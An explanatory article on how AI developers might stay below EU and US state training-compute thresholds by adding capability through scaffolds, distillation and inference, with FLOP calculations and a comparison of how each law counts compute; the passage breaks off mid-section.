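# Staying below AI compute thresholds by moving capability from model weights into scaffolds

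## What a compute threshold is and how a scaffold can get around it

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law gives an AI model's developer extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting. Developers of models below the threshold have fewer duties or none. Lawmakers chose training computation because it roughly tracks what a model can do and developers can estimate it before training starts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for a closer look, but crossing it does not by itself establish that a model is dangerous.

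The threshold applies only to training compute. After training, anyone with access to the model can run it inside software that searches the web, runs programs and calls the model hundreds of times on a single task. This software, called a scaffold or harness, can make the whole system considerably more capable without adding to the training compute. So a model just under the threshold may, inside a scaffold, do some of the things that lawmakers expected only from models above it.

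### Counting the operations

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it can go.

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer multiplies each active weight by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A model with N active weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Training needs more, because after each such forward pass the computer makes a backward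 pass, working out how to change every weight so that the next prediction comes out slightly better. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. Together they come to 6N per token, and over D training tokens the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested this shortcut formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation, which also counted the extra computation that long texts require, gave 4.06 × 10^25. The gap is about 6%, which is small for a rule of thumb with two inputs.

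The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. A model with a trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them per token has an N of 100 billion, so its total number of weights is a poor guide to its training compute.

Training a model with 100 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over the threshold. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, the original training would take about five million chip-hours, or six weeks on 5,000 chips. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 7 million dollars for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so many companies could afford a run of this size.

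A tenth is also less than the error that regulators tolerate. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have passed 10^25.

Inference compute is the number of operations a finished model uses to answer a request or carry out a task. Inference has no backward pass, so the estimate is 2N per token. For the model above that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or one part in 45 billion of the training compute. Total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, here 45 trillion. Popular systems reach this point, and Pistillo and colleagues note that inference compute for a very widely used model can eventually exceed training compute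 by several orders of magnitude.

### The two lines that matter most

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The two thresholds that now matter most are 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 operations in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, 2025).

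In the EU, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is classed as having "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In California, the developer of a model above the state's threshold must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

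Enforcement of the EU rules already in effect began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, credits California's Senate Bill 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

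The figures are older than the models they now apply to. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and governments had urged it to.

The example model, at 9 × 10^24, is just below the European threshold and about one-eleventh of the Californian one. The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it must decide on each model individually, whereas the threshold applies automatically. California's legislators anticipated this kind of gap, acknowledging in the opening findings of Senate Bill 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

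### From a bare model to an agent

Suppose a company releases the example model and a security team wants to use it to find weaknesses in the team's own web server. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* outlines a similar cybersecurity agent, which combines a model below the compute threshold with web retrieval and the ability to run code.

On its own, the model takes in text and returns text based on its weights and the user's input. If someone disclosed a flaw in the server's software a month after training ended, the weights contain no information about it. The model can propose a test, but a person has to run it to find out whether it works.

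Retrieval supplies the missing knowledge. Software searches an outside store, in this case the public catalogue of known software flaws, and adds the relevant entries to the model's input. The model still has to be able to read and apply the facts, but its weights no longer need to contain them.

Tool use provides the missing test. The team's software gives the model a written description of certain programs and the format for calling them, then carries out any call that appears in the model's output. The most general tool is code execution. The software takes whatever program the model has written, runs it on an isolated machine, and feeds the result back as new input, so the model can use the actual result instead of predicting it.

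The scaffold ties these parts together in a loop:

1. It puts the goal, the tool descriptions and a record of the work so far into the model's input.
2. The model produces some reasoning and a next action, such as a search or a test program.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the outcome to the record.
4. It calls the model again with the longer record, and goes on until the model's output marks the task as finished or a spending limit ends it.

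A research assistant can be built the same way as the security agent. It uses scientific papers instead of a catalogue of flaws, and its code analyses data instead of probing a server.

The loop uses inference compute, and long reasoning, where the model generates pages of intermediate working before each action, uses still more. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single task can involve hundreds of calls. If a task takes 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each, it uses three million tokens. At 2N FLOP per token, that is 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 3,000 times the compute for the thousand-token answer but only about one fifteen-millionth of the training compute. Caparelli Piochi also writes that the inference compute of agents can far exceed the compute used to train the underlying model. On these figures, that holds only for a service that handles tens of millions of tasks or more.

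The scaffold does not change the model's weights. Its training compute is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model could once only answer questions and now drives an agent that probes a server, reads the error messages and tries again. Caparelli Piochi calls this problem "threshold decoupling", where a model below the threshold matches frontier models when given enough inference compute but escapes the stricter rules.

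The cybersecurity agent in *The Inference Gap* is a thought experiment, though, with no measured score. Caparelli Piochi's real case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. R1 is a good example of long reasoning making up for limited training compute, but it is weak evidence about scaffolds because it reached those results without search or tools.

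Distillation happens at an earlier stage, during training. A developer trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, so the gain ends up in the student's weights. The example model might have gained some of its skill from worked solutions that a far larger model generated. Its training compute would still be 6ND, using its own N and D, and the Commission's guidelines let a developer leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. A distilled student can also go into a scaffold like any other model.

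### Avoidance, efficiency and third parties

Regulatory arbitrage means deliberately arranging an activity so that it falls outside a rule while keeping the substance the rule was meant to cover. A capable system can also end up below a compute threshold without anyone intending it, which is not arbitrage under this definition.

**Deliberate avoidance** is arbitrage in the strict sense. A developer might stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because the law applies from 10^25, then rely on a scaffold, distillation or long reasoning to make up the missing capability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several techniques a developer could use this way, including distillation and extra inference compute, and list scaffolding as another that deserves study. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the EU's threshold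 "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them any less dangerous.

Wachter, like Pistillo and Villalobos, was writing about incentives, before the duties in either the EU or California applied to anyone. The strength of the incentive depends on how much compute a developer would otherwise have used. Performance improves smoothly with training compute, so a developer who cuts a planned run of 10^25 FLOP by a tenth loses almost no capability. A developer who had planned a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut it by nine tenths to avoid the European rules, and would need very good substitutes for the lost compute.

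**Incidental efficiency** comes from decisions a developer makes for reasons unrelated to the law. Every token a model processes takes 2N operations, so halving N roughly halves the computation behind each answer, which is reason enough to build a small model and train it well. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that algorithmic improvements in language models are equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months. If that pace holds, a level of performance that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 9 × 10^24 in a year and a half. A developer could then match a model that was well above the European threshold while staying just below it, without ever having looked at the AI Act.

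In **third-party scaffolding**, one company trains and releases the model, and someone else, perhaps a start-up or a single programmer, adds the search, the tools and the loop months later. The developer may not know that the agent exists, and the agent's builder hasn't trained a model. Erben and colleagues accept this consequence. They regard inference techniques as outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers because users adopt those techniques downstream.

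European rules also cover companies that modify someone else's model, but the test again depends on training compute. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the indicative test for treating such a company as a provider in its own right is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A scaffold uses no training compute, however much it adds to what the system can do. So, based on compute alone, neither company has the duties that attach to systemic risk.

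The three situations can look identical from outside because the reported training compute is 9 × 10^24 in each. Distinguishing avoidance from efficiency requires evidence of motive, such as internal planning documents or a run that ended early for no technical reason. The categories can also overlap. If a developer publishes a bare model after agreeing that a partner will supply the scaffold, the developer is deliberately avoiding the threshold even though a third party writes the software.

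## Training compute as a stand-in for capability: the case for and against

A developer gains little by staying below a compute threshold if the smaller training run also produces a weaker and safer model. The threshold then works as lawmakers intended, because it exempts the models that least need the extra duties. Defenders of thresholds argue that this usually happens. Critics doubt it for several reasons, some of which would apply even without scaffolds.

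### Why lawmakers count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compare training compute with other measures a regulator could use, such as test results, the number of users or expert estimates of risk. They conclude that training compute is the best available way to pick out models for a closer look.

Heim and Koessler's main reason for using training compute is that it tracks risk indirectly, through a series of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them, and also when they fail, because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

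The other reasons are mostly practical. Developers can calculate training compute easily, and they know it roughly before training starts because they have to budget for the chips. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about 70 million dollars, ten times the cost of a run at the European threshold.

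They also argue that compute thresholds are hard to get around because cutting a model's training compute usually makes it less capable, and therefore less risky. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a company could train a model to do badly on the regulator's test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect.

The premise that training compute tracks capability holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". With that condition, it nearly restates the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and loss, and the evidence for it is good. But legal compute thresholds don't hold the architecture or algorithm fixed. Regulatory arbitrage is possible only where the premise fails, so a developer who wants to avoid the legal duties without losing capability has to change something besides the amount of compute. Better methods or data can put more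 capability into the weights per training operation, while retrieval, tools and long reasoning can add capability outside the weights after training.

Heim and Koessler describe improvements in training efficiency as "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". That is probably right about most developers' motives, but it doesn't help a regulator determine whether the models below the threshold are dangerous.

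### Small models that outperform larger ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that a fixed threshold makes sense only if a given amount of compute means roughly the same risk from year to year and someone can predict the amount at which a dangerous ability will appear. Hooker thinks both assumptions are false.

Hooker challenges the first with results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Within two years, the best daily score among models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from about 39% to 77%. Aya 23 8B, with eight billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques applied after the main training run.

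Hooker challenges the second by noting that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. President Biden's executive order set the one specialised threshold, a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, continues the argument with data on more than 5,000 downloadable models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and tracked the model size needed to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That was a respectable score, since the highest average on the leaderboard was 52%.

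Puri then estimated the computation used in several simulated attacks based on documented cases, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes. All of them used models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Ten V100s, which are older Nvidia data-centre chips, would have provided more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the attacks, and Puri notes that such a cluster costs only thousands of dollars second-hand. A compute limit low enough to cover the attacks would also cover ordinary business and academic work, such as predicting protein structures, which needed more computation.

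This evidence is weaker against training-compute thresholds than it first appears. Hooker and Puri compare leaderboard models by number of weights, whereas the legal thresholds are set in training operations. Under the 6ND formula, a developer who cuts the number of weights tenfold and trains on ten times as much text uses the same amount of compute. Some of the tenfold fall in weights may come from that trade, which would not move a model relative to the threshold. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and that models of this size may not yet be able to carry out every campaign.

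The duties on the largest models mainly address catastrophic risks, and most defenders of thresholds would agree that fraud and fake images need other laws. Puri's data still show that useful capability can spread quickly into models that run on ordinary hardware, where regulators are much less likely to see how people use them.

### Compute as a cost that companies want to cut

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold adds to the pressure AI developers already face to use less compute. Compute costs money, so companies try to spend less on it whether or not a law gives them another reason to. Ball contrasts them with banks, which American law regulates more strictly as they get bigger. This creates some bad incentives, but banks generally want to grow anyway.

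Ball sees this pressure at both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have to economise because they can't get enough chips, while the largest companies do so because a small percentage saving is worth millions of dollars. One of Ball's examples is a downloadable model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many weights.

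The largest companies haven't responded with smaller training runs, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. These companies have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models, and they have also increased their spending. Ball's argument fits developers behind the frontier better. They have less money, they are more likely to be planning runs near 10^25 FLOP, and both the savings and the lighter regulation give them reason to choose smaller runs.

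### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of capability. The older estimates are fairly close together. The doubling every nine months cited in the previous section works out to a factor of 2.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other figures, all between roughly three and four, including a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

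Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability C, the compute F required therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

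The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of four, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of twenty. Across all three families, the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently for their date, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. This measures how quickly the training compute that other developers need to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is the rate that matters for a threshold. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the sixfold estimate, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026),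 with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks several times a year is a safe description. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test after about the same training compute, which implies a rate of two to five times a year.

If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by a factor of r³ over three years. The table shows this for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is ten times the European threshold and equal to the Californian one.

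| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Fall over three years | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the interval in Ho's 2026 post | 8× | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3× | Older estimates | 27× | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 216× | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10× | Best guess in Ho's 2026 post | 1,000× | 10^23 FLOP |
| 60× | High estimate from MIRI | 216,000× | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

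After three years, the capability would still require a training run above the European threshold only at the lowest rate. At the sixfold rate, a developer who kept training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would by then, without a scaffold, match a model that takes about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train today, nearly twenty times the Californian threshold.

The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that a single H100 chip, running at half its peak speed, could reproduce one of today's very large training runs in about eleven days, the time it takes to perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations. A rate measured over two years, on models that may have been tuned to the tests, probably can't continue for another three.

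Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without improvements made over the past decade. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale, while earlier research had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Much of the difference seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold when the researchers set a lower target for the model's error. The improvements also overlapped, so together they produced a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

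If large runs benefit most from new methods, very small models may gain capability more slowly than the headline rates imply. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is large enough that it would probably get most of the benefit. Nobody has tested this directly, however. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to about 10^23, a hundredth of the European threshold.

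A growing number of models exceed any fixed compute threshold, even as older capabilities come to require less compute than the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Compute is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $7 million now will cost about $2 million in three years.

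Ball presents this as a dilemma for regulators. If they raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Heim and Koessler recognise the same tension. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold and the burden on small companies as a reason to raise it.

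### Capability added outside the weights

The arguments so far are mostly about algorithmic progress, meaning how much capability a developer gets into the weights for each training operation. Hooker also argues that a threshold counts the operations behind one model, while a product's capability depends on the whole system around that model. This applies directly to scaffolds. Besides retrieval and tools, Hooker mentions long inputs, which can contain entire books, and products that pass work through several models in turn. Two systems with the same official compute total can therefore pose very different risks.

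Hooker cites research finding that a subset of such techniques yields gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler cite the same range for improvements made after the main training run but draw a milder conclusion. They advise regulators to choose a threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT, and to consider a roughly tenfold safety margin for techniques not yet invented. They also expect the ranking of models to stay much the same, because scaffolds help large models too, and some techniques help large models more.

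A tenfold margin covers a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one, and algorithmic progress alone would use it up in about 15 months at a sixfold yearly rate. Heim and Koessler also wrote before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, so they had not seen how much long reasoning could add to capability.

Their point about ranking is a good one if the aim is to regulate whichever models are most advanced. The EU's AI Act leans this way, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack only needs a system that can do the job, whether or not a better one exists.

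The two sources of capability are hard to separate in practice. The scores that Ho and colleagues used for models such as o3 and GPT-5 came from settings that allow a lot of reasoning, and many of the outside tests used different scaffolds for different models, so part of the sixfold yearly gain may come from inference compute. But they left out distilled models, so a developer with access to a strong teacher might gain more than sixfold a year.

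### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders reply that most of these criticisms expect too much from a threshold, which is a first filter and can be crude as long as it rarely misses a model that matters. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators impose restrictions only if the tests find any. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive testing, which large companies could afford and many start-ups couldn't. Heim and Koessler make a similar case and argue that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for.

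Whether it does so depends on where new dangers appear. The Transformer article argues that they will probably emerge first in the models with the most training compute, because the largest training runs had consistently produced the most advanced language models. There has since been at least one exception. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a much higher capability score, 2.65 against 2.09. The defence can still hold, because it only needs new dangers to appear somewhere above the threshold, not necessarily in the largest model. That is a reasonable expectation for now, since frontier training compute is still growing fivefold a year.

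A compute threshold is a much less useful filter once a dangerous capability starts to spread. The Transformer article deliberately leaves that problem aside, but it is central to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. This is much stricter than an ordinary threshold, but one of the conditions applies to both: the models that developers can train below the limit have to remain safe. If efficiency keeps improving, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to meet that condition.

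*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that the delay has some value because finding a danger first at the frontier gives developers and governments time to prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous capability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it would be about 25 months before someone could train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP. If it falls sixfold each year, it would be about 15 months.

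A scaffold can shorten this period. If it raises capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the smaller developer has only a twofold gap left to close, which takes less than five months at the sixfold rate. This assumes that the original tests used the bare model. If the testers had tested the large model in the same scaffold, and it helped both models equally, they would have found the capability in an earlier, smaller model and still had the full 15 months.

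## What each law counts towards the threshold

Scaffolds, teacher models and long reasoning all need computation at some stage. Whether that computation counts towards a legal threshold depends on which operations the law includes in the total. The four relevant laws use only two counting rules. The EU's AI Act has one, and California's Senate Bill 53 has the other, which New York copied in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois copied in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

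### The two counting rules

Article 51 of the AI Act applies the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The article doesn't explain what "cumulative" covers, but the Act's preamble partly does, in a passage reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The total includes computation for anything meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

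Most of the detail on what counts under the EU's AI Act is in an annex to guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The general rule is that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and the annex gives examples of what to include and leave out. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

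California's rule is much shorter, and the act has no annex of examples. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the text kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, this total includes the compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

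The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also use the same threshold and counting clause. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using the same core template.

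| Source of capability | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count, including after release | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts if the data are private, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
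| Inference for users | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Building a retrieval store | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tools and scaffold code | Do not count | Not mentioned, unless a scaffold is a "material modification" |
| Fine-tuning by an unrelated company | Separate test, set at a third of the original compute | Not part of the original developer's total |

### Computation that changes the weights

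All four laws count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

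Reinforcement learning involves inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. Those attempts contribute to the final weights, so the compute used to generate them falls under the Commission's general rule. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. The Commission lets them leave out the compute used to train the reward model, but lists no such exemption for running it.

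The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, including after release, as development of the same model. The European count therefore continues after release, although the preamble's words "prior to deployment" might suggest that it stops there. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use.

The example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is 10^24 below the European threshold. Its developer could use up that margin by training the model to be a better agent. The agent task described earlier, with 300 calls of 10,000 tokens, takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP to run. Training on all three million tokens would take another 1.8 × 10^18, bringing the total to 2.4 × 10^18 per task. The model would reach the threshold after about 420,000 such tasks. If customers ran the same number of tasks and the developer never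 trained on the records, none of that computation would count.

The Commission also excludes computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments to find a more efficient training method. A developer could therefore use a great deal of compute looking for a better method and count only the training that produced the released weights. This exclusion is hard to avoid, because much of what a developer learns goes into several later models, but it leaves algorithmic progress out of the total.

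Using less precise arithmetic doesn't reduce the total, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The state acts also count integer operations, whereas Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones. That difference would matter only if someone trained a large model mostly with integer operations.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data aren't publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated them, including those for samples the developer discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten.

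Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a large difference. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active weights generated a tenth of the example model's 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per weight, generating those 1.5 trillion tokens took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6ND formula omits this compute because it covers only the student's own training. Adding it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. If the developer kept only one in ten generated tokens, generating the data would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's own training.

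The rule doesn't cover publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission excludes because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who collects text from the web, but the exclusion, read literally, also covers a developer who generates a data set and then publishes it. In the example, publishing the data set would bring the total back down to 9 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

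The total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP adds only the compute used to generate its private outputs. This would be true even if the same company trained both models and never released the teacher.

The Commission is stricter when a developer reuses weights. If a new model combines the weights of older models, or starts from them, the compute that trained those weights counts towards the new model's total. But developers make some smaller models by cutting parts out of a large model and then training what remains on the large model's outputs. The guidelines don't specify whether the large model's training compute then counts, as the rule on reused weights suggests, or is left out, as the exclusion for distillation suggests.

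The state clause mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation. American statutes often use "include" to introduce an open list, so a regulator could argue that the computing power used to train the model includes what was used to make its training data. That argument would be weaker than in Europe, where the preamble mentions synthetic data generation. The case for counting a teacher model's training is weaker still, because that training is neither the student's original training run nor a modification of the student.

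### New York's repealed distillation clause

New York originally had a rule for distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

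The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause by replacing the whole article with one based on California's law, which has no such clause. Some confusion remains because a National Law Review piece, written before the amendment was enacted, said that distilled models would still be covered.

The original clause could have covered the example model, but only if the teacher also qualified. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, the example model's run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP costs a little over $6 million, which is above the $5 million minimum. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the teacher would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to pass the $100 million cost test.

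Even then, the clause would mostly have affected large companies. The bill placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have been exempt, while a company that had already trained a qualifying teacher model would have been covered when it released a smaller version. The fixed minimum would also have become easier to stay under as compute got cheaper. At the current rate of decline, the example run would cost less than $2 million in three years.

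The 2025 bill also addressed inference and scaffolds, though only for models that already qualified. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether a frontier model became more dangerous when "executed with increased computational resources" or "combined with other software". The amendment removed that wording too.

### Inference, retrieval and tools

None of the four laws adds the computation used to answer customers' requests to a model's training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European threshold with President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The European Commission, however, does count inference that generates private training data, so the same forward pass can count or not depending on how the developer uses the output. The Commission's guidelines have no separate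 rule for records that a model generated for a paying customer and that the developer later used for training.

Building a retrieval store takes some computation, because software commonly makes documents searchable by meaning by using a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. With a model of one billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, this takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Someone could argue that this computation contributes to the main model's capabilities and should count towards the European total. But it doesn't change the main model's weights, and it is only a five-thousandth of what the example model has left before it reaches 10^25 FLOP.

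Creating tools and scaffold code takes even less computation. The Commission can consider tools when deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria for that decision, Annex XIII of the Act, which include training compute, the number of weights and the size of the data set. A provider above the threshold who argues that its model doesn't pose systemic risk is also advised to tell the Commission about expected tool use. Neither process converts tools into FLOP and adds them to the total.

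### Whether a scaffold is a "material modification"

After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, California's clause lists "other material modifications", which the act doesn't define. That phrase might cover scaffolds, since a scaffold can make a material difference to what a model does.

The act's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" gives this reading some support. It describes a "machine-based system" with some level of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which sounds more like an agent with tools than a file of weights. If the model is the whole system, adding a search tool and a loop modifies it. New York uses the same definition, but Illinois doesn't define the term, so the argument is weaker there.

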